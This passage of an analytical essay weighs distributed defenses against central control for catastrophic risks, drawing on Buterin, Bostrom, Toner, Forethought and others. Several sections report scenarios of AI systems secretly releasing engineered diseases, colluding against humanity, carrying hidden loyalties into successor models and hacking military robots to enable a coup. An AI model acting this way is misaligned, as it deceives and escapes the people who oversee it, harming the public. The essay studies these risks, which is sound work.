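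*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes plans to distribute $350,000 this way, with traders betting on the jurors' judgments. A project with a weight of 10% would receive $35,000. If jurors decided that 80% of its value came from its own work, it would keep $28,000, and the other $7,000 would go to the software it depends on. A project that tried to inflate its own price could lose money to better-informed traders. But a committee of three people decides which judgments count, so deep funding still involves some central discretion.

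Reliable judgments are hard to get. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) found that jurors in an earlier trial disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences. The typical juror rated one project five times as valuable as another, while the ratings taken together implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, which helped the first project get about a quarter of all the funding.

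Niemerg built a better interface, with AI summaries that jurors liked, but only about 20 people completed the process in three months. He concluded that the main obstacle was motivation. Careful judgments are a public good too, and experts free ride on each other's work. Niemerg suggests requiring every funded project to supply a juror. This would provide more knowledgeable jurors, but they would all have a financial interest in the result.

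### Liability and empty pockets

Liability can lead people to fund protection without a sponsor, because those who expect to owe damages have a reason to spend money on preventing harm. Buterin thinks it makes most sense to hold users of AI liable, since they decide what to do with it. He also considers liability for the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, because they have more money and a lot of influence over its safety.

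His most unusual proposal is to make owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If an AI hijacked a company's servers to attack a power grid, the company would owe damages along with anyone else at fault. Companies would then have a reason to secure their servers, and officials would not have to prescribe how.

The right liability rule depends on how the protections combine. When efforts add up, Varian finds that a rule can work if whoever could have prevented a failure most cheaply pays its full cost. This doesn't work in general for linked machines, because an owner who expects full compensation for any break-in has little reason to protect her own machine, and one unprotected machine is enough to endanger the rest. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which owners who take a required level of care owe nothing. Somebody has to set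 that level, so even this decentralized method needs a court or regulator that understands computer security.

Defendants may also be unable to pay. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs a system that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $1 million a year to remove the danger, even though that is a tenth of the expected damage.

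Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer has enough money to be worth suing, so developers would still want to sell products that don't get their customers sued. This is reasonable for ordinary harm, but not for disasters whose damages exceed the assets of any customer or developer. The law could require insurance, but insurers can also go bankrupt.

### Finland's shared preparations

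Finland combines private shelters with central organization. The law requires the owners of most new residential and office buildings above 1,200 square meters to build and pay for a shelter. The country has about 50,500 shelters, most of them private, with room for roughly 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. In normal times people use them as storerooms, gyms or parking garages, but owners must be able to ready them within 72 hours. Total protection is roughly the sum of what each shelter provides, so one owner's neglect mainly endangers the people in that building.

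The state handles some tasks that individuals would do badly. Its National Emergency Supply Agency keeps reserves of fuel, grain and medical supplies, financed largely by a levy on energy. Few households could store months' worth of fuel, and each would be tempted to rely on its neighbors' supplies. Companies in important industries plan for disruptions with the agency, and voluntary organizations help teach people to manage at home for three days without assistance. Since 1961, national courses have brought together leaders from government, business and civil society so that they know each other before a crisis.

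In spring 2020, the agency bought masks from China that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its director resigned. When one agency buys for everyone, one bad purchase can leave many hospitals short. The modern shelters have never been through a war. Finland is good evidence that a democracy can keep up this kind of cooperation for decades, but weaker evidence of how well it would work in a major attack.

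The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements of this general type, in which many centers of decision-making operate at different scales and with some independence from each other. She called them polycentric. Her research on American police is some of the best evidence that different tasks need providers of different sizes. As she explained in her 2009 Nobel lecture, small departments did at least as well as large ones at direct services such as patrols, but metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organizations ran the crime laboratories and radio communications.

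Finland is only partly polycentric by this definition. Owners, companies and local authorities make many decisions, but parliament sets the main rules, and an owner who dislikes the shelter requirement can't opt out. This compulsion limits free riding, but it is more than supporters of d/acc would like. There is no world parliament to collect a similar levy for vaccine research, so governments would have to agree on how to share the cost while each still had a reason to let the others pay.

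## When one attacker is enough

A government can require defenses at home, as Finland does when it makes landlords build shelters, but it can't make every other government monitor its laboratories. For most dangers this is tolerable, because a country that protects itself badly mainly harms its own people. It would be far less tolerable if one person in that country could kill millions elsewhere. One poorly protected country would then endanger all the others, as a single unpatched computer can expose a whole network. The best argument for central control starts from this possibility.

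### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an alternative history in which anybody can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom considers it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

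Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to cooperate when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

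Whether a technology counts as a black ball depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects civilization would probably be gone within a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

### The arithmetic of many actors

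A short calculation shows why the number of people with access to such a weapon matters so much. If N people or groups can attack, each successfully does so with probability p in a given year when nothing stops them, and defense stops a share d of the attacks, then the chance of at least one success that year is

P = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))ᴺ

The table uses an illustrative p of 1 in 100,000.

| Capable actors | Yearly chance without defense | Yearly chance if defense stops 99% | Share defense must stop to hold the chance near 0.1% |
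|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% | None |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 9.5% | 99.99% |

If 10,000 actors are capable of an attack, a defense that stops 99% of attacks turns a serious yearly risk into a small one. If a million are capable, the same defense leaves as much risk as 10,000 would pose with no defense. Each time the number of actors grows tenfold, the share of attacks that get through must fall tenfold to keep the risk the same.

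The calculation assumes that every actor poses the same risk, that they act independently, that defense works equally well against all of them, and that any success is a catastrophe. Some of these assumptions understate the risk and others overstate it. Bostrom expects one attack to make the option obvious to others, so attacks could come in clusters. An attacker who discovers how to get past a widely used defense could also tell other attackers how to do it. But the first people able to use a new technology are often specialists whose employers can screen them, and air filters that fail to stop an outbreak still make it smaller.

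The least certain number is p, the risk per actor. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If p were 1 in 10 million, a million capable actors would produce a yearly risk of 9.5% without any defense and 0.1% with the 99% defense, the same as in the row for 10,000 actors. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them had the weapon and each tried once, a 99% defense would let about 80 through. Nobody can measure how many people would use a weapon that doesn't exist, so much of this disagreement depends on guesses about human nature.

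### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Bostrom considers gentler remedies first. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone willing to die.

Persuading people not to want destruction would also help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by about 5–10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be one, a thousand or anything between. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed is between half the old total and the old total. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, while the possible numbers span perhaps three to six powers of ten.

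By the same reasoning, stopping 99% of attackers would cut their number by two powers of ten and remove roughly between a third and two thirds of the risk. That would be a huge achievement for filters and vaccines, but Bostrom wants a general ability to prevent these attacks almost without exception.

This leads Bostrom to preventive policing. In his most vivid example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Policing inside each country would not be enough, because one state that refused to take part could shelter an attacker. Governments may also have their own reasons to strike first, and better surveillance of citizens might even make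 wars between them worse. So Bostrom adds global governance strong enough to bind states on the most serious matters.

With a million actors and p at 1 in 100,000, police who use surveillance to intercept 99% of attackers leave the same 9.5% yearly risk as filters that stop 99%. Unlike filters, surveillance also produces false alarms, as warning systems for military crises do. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and surveillance software correctly flags 99% of plotters but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 8 billion people, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is about a tenth of the number this software would flag.

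He says he has left most of the arguments against surveillance out of his paper, so it is not a recommendation. He also suggests starting with partial measures, including better air filtration and closer tracking of dangerous biological materials. He disagrees with d/acc mainly about dangers for which no affordable protection exists, because building more defenses does not help with those, however early the work starts.

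### When AI arrives before the defenses

The objection Buterin found most compelling was about time. In *d/acc*, he writes that people concerned about AI safety told him his program would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but they thought AI might match human abilities in about three years and far exceed them three years later. Refitting the world's buildings and rewriting its software could take much longer. If so, somebody has to slow down bad technology as well as speed up good technology.

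The ozone layer, one of Buterin's examples of deliberate repair, offers little reassurance here. It deteriorated slowly enough for people to study the problem, negotiate and change their products. A weapon that kills most of humanity on its first use would leave no second chance to defend against it.

In 2024 Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9%. He also said that giving all power to one organization to prevent this could create a totalitarian world government that nobody could escape. Any emergency measure he could accept therefore had to be strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project but too limited to become a government.

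### An emergency brake on computing

Buterin's answer in *d/acc* is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. He would choose it only if convinced that liability rules were too weak. The cut would gain time at a critical moment, and he thinks a year of work under wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

In the most detailed version, manufacturers put a trusted component into every industrial AI chip. To keep running, the chip needs three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties. The signatures are the same for all chips, so the bodies cannot in practice keep one company's data center running while they shut down another's.

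This concedes quite a lot. Three organizations would be able to halt most of the world's AI, and inspectors would have to check that manufacturers and owners had not disabled the component. It is hard to call that distributed defense. But Buterin gives several reasons for thinking the power would stay limited:

- It would cause developers little harm until someone used it.
- It would leave out consumer devices. The nuisance of going online every week for a signature would also create resistance to extending it to them.
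- The all-or-nothing design would make it difficult to exempt an army or a favored company.
- It controls computing power, which has mattered for every generation of AI so far, so the rule should not go out of date as quickly as one based on training costs.

The signatures resemble a safeguard that Bostrom suggests for mass surveillance, under which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Bostrom's rule makes a dangerous power hard to use, because everyone has to agree. The signatures have nearly the opposite effect, since any one party can stop the chips by refusing to sign, and Buterin relies on this power being too blunt to favor anyone.

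Requiring all three bodies to sign leaves room for mistakes and blackmail. If each body had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, through a technical fault or an internal quarrel, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14%. A body could also threaten to withhold its signature to get something it wanted. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce both problems, but two bodies could then keep the chips running while the third was trying to stop a disaster.

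The pause also would not stop a lone attacker who already has a dangerous model on a home computer. Buterin calls the pause and liability rules temporary stopgaps, and estimates that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. So he has conceded that a central authority may be necessary to slow the most advanced AI in an emergency, but not that the police must watch everyone. Even that concession may be out of date, since he reportedly considered slowing AI hopeless by November 2026.

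### If both sides have powerful AI

Buterin's most direct reply to Bostrom came in July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin 2025). "AI 2027", published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that in this scenario the attacker gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

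For airborne disease, he guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine of infected people by a factor of 3, and better immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. By a common estimate, one person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. The reduction would bring this down to about 0.8, so measles would die out.

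The reduction would be smaller for the disease in the scenario, because people cannot quarantine if nobody knows they are infected. Without quarantine, transmission falls only sixfold, so a virus as contagious as measles would still infect 2.5 people per case and keep spreading. Buterin's defense therefore depends on devices that detect the outbreak early by sequencing unfamiliar viruses from the environment.

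He accepts that a war with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks a good chance that the attack would at least partially fail might deter an AI that is already in a powerful position and has a lot to lose. This is a reasonable argument about Consensus-1, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members cannot be deterred, so the defense has to stop their attacks.

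Buterin also rejects universal surveillance as the answer to a vulnerable world. He argues that it would need a single dominant power to run it, and that a powerful AI could take over the system and use it to attack. He prefers to "armor the sheep", meaning to protect potential victims rather than hunt down every attacker. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes the same preference in terms of "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom.

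When time is short, though, he moves closer to the 2021 agenda. Protecting everyone against AI manipulation is very difficult within a few years. If everything important happens within one election cycle, he writes, the people who most need good tools are direct decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and some company employees. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to improve the judgment of roughly the same people.

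### Whether a rival AI would help

Kokotajlo replied in an online discussion of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that building one dominant AI is a bad plan, but doubted that a capable and trustworthy rival would exist. He expected that the leading companies would have merged or crushed their competitors by the time of the attack. Even a six-month lead might be too large for the defenders to overcome, since the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed. A company that made its AI safe would probably fall more than three months behind for that reason alone.

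Tom Davidson answered that six months matters less if an attacker needs years to build its factories and robots. Lukas Finnveden raised a separate concern that the leading AIs, if they all have bad goals, might work together against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with people and expose the others. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer it enough to do so, or to know which AI to believe.

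Buterin had a similar worry. He told 80,000 Hours that a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, could let its discoverer find all the next improvements first and take over everything. His reply to "AI 2027" is persuasive only if nothing like that happens. Kokotajlo thinks that offense generally beats defense where AI is concerned, and wants international coordination to govern its development. He compares this to the UN Security Council, which he does not regard as a dangerous kind of central power. Buterin is more optimistic about defense but also wants an international agreement. He thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI, and adds that governments must not exempt their militaries, which he sees as the main source of the risk.

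### Adaptation buffers

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, focuses more on human attackers. It responds to a strategy from Hendrycks (lead author of the 2021 agenda), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shares the fear of misuse but thinks that restricting access indefinitely would be both ineffective and harmful to freedom.

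Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced AI and controlling a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. The most advanced AI at any moment is expensive, so a government can keep track of the few organizations able to build it. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year. If it costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by nine-tenths each year, it will cost $10,000 after four years. To keep that capability from spreading, a government would have to watch more and more people and would still miss more of them. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because of the traces in the soil. Buterin's brake is aimed at the most advanced AI, while the threat from Bostrom's lone attacker comes from the spread of a fixed capability.

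Toner recommends using the time before the capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, develop broad-spectrum antivirals and help hospitals and utilities prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by recognizing a dangerous capability earlier. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025.

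If the number of capable actors rises tenfold a year, the world moves down one row of the earlier table each year. A one-year delay keeps it in the same row for an extra year, but this only postpones the danger unless defenders use that year to cut the share of successful attacks by another 90%.

Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. She is pessimistic about how the world would fare if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together within a few years. She also sets aside the risk that AI systems take control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are. Her strategy answers the objection about short timelines only if the buffers turn out to be long enough.

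### Resilience as ordinary policy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made the academic case for this approach slightly earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that as the number of developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control which systems are developed and how they spread, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They proposed reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread.

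Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience one of the main defenses in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They are better known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations are slow to adopt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they explain that their case on misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much protection society builds. It does not depend on slow adoption, since an attacker has no organization to reform.

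They think a biological attack gives defenders several chances to stop it. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI makes one step certain, the chance rises only to about 6%, and screening orders for synthetic DNA could push it back down. But if AI raises the chance of completing each step to 90%, the overall chance is 59%. Their argument is strong as long as AI helps much more with information than with laboratory work.

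Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions extraordinary to the extent that they take effect before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. Buterin's computing pause has at least the first two. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a society relying on restricted access has a single point of failure, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo the restrictions. They expect restrictions to gain little time because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

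Much of the evidence for distributed defense comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with better browsers, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Those failures were survivable, so they don't answer the objection that the first mistake with AI might not be. Distributed defense also sometimes needs central authority. DNA screening works best if every supplier has to do it, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't, and making it compulsory everywhere would require some of the global governance that Bostrom wants.

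Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. The arms-control specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organizations can design regulations. A government that is too slow to regulate a new model may also be too slow to pay for filters and DNA screening after the model's release, but it can start on these defenses years before anyone builds the model.

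## When the protector is the danger

A government fast and capable enough to protect its people can also turn its tools against them. Buterin distrusts central protection for this reason, and argues that AI could remove two limits that used to restrain rulers. In *d/acc* and elsewhere, he also points to recent cases where, in his view, people with central authority made things worse.

### Rulers with unlimited attention

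In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin starts from the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away." An emperor could attend to only a few matters and had to rely on local officials who had their own ideas. So people in remote places had some practical freedom even under a despot, and opponents of a bad regime had somewhere to regroup. Modern transport made distance matter less, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. He expects AI to remove the limit on attention too.

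He uses OpenAI as the comparison. At the time, it served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or one for every 200,000 customers. In the late 1980s, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, roughly one for every 180. At OpenAI's ratio, 80 staff would have been enough. This exaggerates the danger, since chatbots don't make arrests, but much of the secret police's work was listening, reading and filing, and software can do a lot of that.

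Buterin, who was born in Russia, told 80,000 Hours how he believes the police there handle protests. They let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to identify participants, and knock on their doors days or months later. This takes fewer officers than breaking up a crowd, and it avoids a street clash that people could film.

Hungary's parliament gave its police a similar ability in March 2025, when it allowed them to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalize them. Punishing that many people is still politically difficult, even if facial recognition makes them easy to identify.

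### Soldiers who cannot refuse

The other limit is that rulers need people to carry out their orders. Buterin writes that individuals using their own judgment prevented nuclear wars, allowed the Berlin Wall to open and saved lives during the Holocaust. A ruler also has to give soldiers and the public some reason for a war, and even a dishonest reason takes time to spread. Buterin writes that a dictator with an army of robots could get drunk at 10 p.m. and have an invasion under way before midnight.

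Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through 20 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 36%. If automation leaves only three officers in the chain, the chance rises to 86%, and if it leaves none, nobody can refuse. Real officers don't decide independently, and a commander can replace one who refuses. Human soldiers have carried out many massacres, so the possibility of refusal is an unreliable check, but even the worst rulers of the past could not completely remove it.

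Buterin asks people who trust their own government, and so may not find any of this alarming, to imagine letting a randomly chosen major government take over the world. Few people would accept that risk, whatever they think of their current government.

### The OpenAI board

Buterin's most detailed example is the company OpenAI. In November 2023, the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after employees threatened to leave. Buterin called the arrangement an abject failure because a handful of unaccountable people had made a major decision based on secret information without explaining it. The board included Helen Toner, who later proposed adaptation buffers.

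After the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate but published only a summary. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips* (Gerut, 2024) reports the firm's conclusion that the directors had not realized they would destabilize the company and had not let Altman respond to their concerns first. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes the new chair as saying that the dispute was about trust, not product safety. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that the firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

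People still disagree about whether the directors were right. In 2026, several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, said he had gathered evidence of a pattern of deception by Altman, and that Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given little justification for it. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said she had increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business, according to Piedmont Exedra.

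This case supports Buterin's objection to secrecy better than his objection to central power. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, who ran one of the most powerful AI companies in the world, but could not make the decision last a week. If they had explained their reasons, more employees might have supported them. A board with less authority would have been even less of a check on Altman.

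### Covid and the military

Buterin is roughly right that the World Health Organization (WHO) failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. The WHO told the public in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne, and did not clearly accept airborne spread in its public guidance until 2021. The mistake is especially relevant to d/acc, because people who think they catch a virus from surfaces have little reason to buy air filters. But central authority did not silence the scientists who disagreed. More than 200 of them published an open appeal in July 2020, and their view eventually prevailed.

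His claim about the origin of the virus is much less certain, and he writes cautiously that research funded by several governments "may have been" the source. In January 2025, the CIA considered a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June, a WHO advisory group concluded that the evidence favored spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. A better example is the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

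Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules. The European Union's AI Act does exclude systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, although militaries must still obey the laws of war. His claim that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe is a guess.

### Coups that need fewer people

Forethought, a research organization, examines the danger of automated armies in more detail. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could make their support unnecessary in three ways:

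- A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A president who is formally commander-in-chief has a plausible reason to demand that military robots obey him. In a crisis, the army might deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do if he ordered something illegal.
- The head of an AI company could secretly build systems loyal to himself. These systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation of AI they help to design, until it reached military robots that had passed every safety test.
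- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, build weapons in secret or plan a slower takeover that stays within the law.

A slower takeover might not require new laws. Governments often lack the staff to use their existing powers fully. Suppose tax inspectors can check 1% of returns, half of all returns contain a mistake, and an opposition party has 100,000 donors. Random checks would find mistakes in about 500 of the donors' returns. If AI checked every return, the government would have a legal pretext to pursue about 50,000 donors, and it could overlook the same mistakes by its own supporters.

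Most of these scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy. Taking over an army's robots also requires the army to have deployed many of them, although a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

Forethought wants developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help insert hidden loyalties. Independent auditors would examine the models, the training data and the code, and security would have to protect against even a company's own executives. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto them.

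Governments would also buy military AI from several suppliers, which works only if the suppliers are independent. If five companies each provide a fifth of an army's drones, one disloyal company controls 20% of them. But if all five use the same AI model to design the drones, whoever secretly controls that model could control them all.

These safeguards divide power among institutions without giving everyone access to every AI capability. Forethought wants AI that helps with strategy to be widely available, but would restrict military research capabilities to a limited group overseen by several government bodies. The forum post *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model spread, a smaller group could cause enough disruption at the right moment to help a coup succeed. Because secrecy makes a coup easier for the few people with access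 and unrestricted release makes one easier for outsiders, Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities among several bodies that monitor each other. It also opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, such as model theft.

### States that no longer need their people

A government could also stop serving its people without a coup or anyone intending harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states are responsive partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and apply the law. This need gives citizens influence even between elections, and it restrains dictators to some degree.

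Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and all workers earn the same. If a tenth of them go on strike and stop paying taxes, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies grow until work provides only 20% of revenue, the same strike costs it 2%. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government has less reason to meet their demands.

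Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments often depend less on their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That suggests governments should strengthen their institutions before AI revenue arrives.

The law could become less responsive too. Officials now use discretion when they apply a rule, and judges can refuse to interpret it cruelly. If AI drafts and interprets most laws, citizens might need another AI to tell them their rights. Each step toward automation could look like an improvement, with quicker decisions and less petty corruption. Countries that kept people in these roles might fall behind rivals that did not, so even a well-meaning government would be under pressure to automate.

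The obvious remedies can create new problems. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their livelihood on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden," because people address an economic problem by relying more on a government that is becoming less accountable.

They propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and the complexity of legislation. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors, and develop AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

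Distributing AI widely would not necessarily stop it either, because a thousand companies and a hundred governments could each decide to replace people for their own reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument is much weaker if progress stalls while governments still need most of their workers. Even so, a country could lose part of its accountability long before AI can do every job.

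### Better judgment and greater power

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. Yet they also recommend investing in forecasting tools to help people anticipate and avoid problems. The 2021 agenda's tools for leaders raise the same difficulty, some more seriously than others.

| Tool | What officials learn | Protective use | Abusive use | What limits abuse |
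|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of unrest | Which towns are likely to see violence | Send mediators | Send riot police to stop a peaceful protest | Officials still need police, and names if they want to make arrests in advance |
| Fraud detector | Which people or companies have suspicious records | Recover stolen money | Investigate only opponents | Investigators, appeals and courts |
| Population-wide monitor | Where everyone is and whom they meet | Find someone planning a bombing | Find the organizers of a protest | Rules about who may search the records |

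The forecast makes the government's existing powers more effective. Suppose a protest will start in one of a country's 20 towns, and the government has enough riot police for two. If it chooses two towns at random, it has a 10% chance of having police at the protest. If a forecast narrows the list to four towns, including the right one, the chance rises to 50%. Publishing the forecast would help balance this advantage, because lawyers and journalists could go to the same four towns.

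Whether a fraud detector protects people depends largely on whom the government uses it to investigate. Dutch officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that selected people for checks, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A detector could instead check the officials who award public contracts. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the task of keeping corruption out of public contracts. A state agency had developed Diella, and that December prosecutors accused the agency's head of rigging contracts. An independent auditor would be a better owner for such a tool than an agency that awards contracts.

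The monitor is far more dangerous because the same search serves good and bad uses. Officials look up where a person went and whom they met, whether that person is planning a bombing or a march. Once the government has built the monitor, abusing it requires no new equipment and hardly any extra staff.

A practical test is whether a tool would still be useful if it could not identify anyone. An outbreak forecast would be, since a health ministry can prepare hospital beds without knowing who is ill. A fraud detector would have some use, because it could find loopholes in benefit rules before anyone exploits them. A system that monitors the whole population would lose most of its purpose. The forecasts in the 2021 agenda mostly pass this test, although a government could combine them with tools that don't.

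### Who restrains the protector

The case against central power is weaker when the center consists of several institutions with different jobs. Courts, legislatures and auditors are central institutions too, and much of their work is restraining others. OpenAI's board gave the public almost no explanation for firing Sam Altman in 2023, and the company didn't release the full investigation, but two and a half years later a court had the people involved answer questions under oath. Forethought similarly relies on legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and protected whistleblowers.

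But a court has no army and depends on police and officials to obey its rulings. AI could let a ruler do without their cooperation. If an automated army technically required the court's approval to act, as with the digital signatures in Buterin's computing pause, a ruler could not simply ignore a refusal, but someone would still have to stop him from removing the requirement.

A weak center can also leave people exposed to abuse by someone closer, as Buterin concedes. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal troops to escort them in. The federal government protected the students from their own state's government in a way that distributed defenses such as air filters and encrypted phones could not have.

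Open markets can also concentrate power. Forethought notes that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI models. Developing a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If development costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less and grow further, even if no government favors it.

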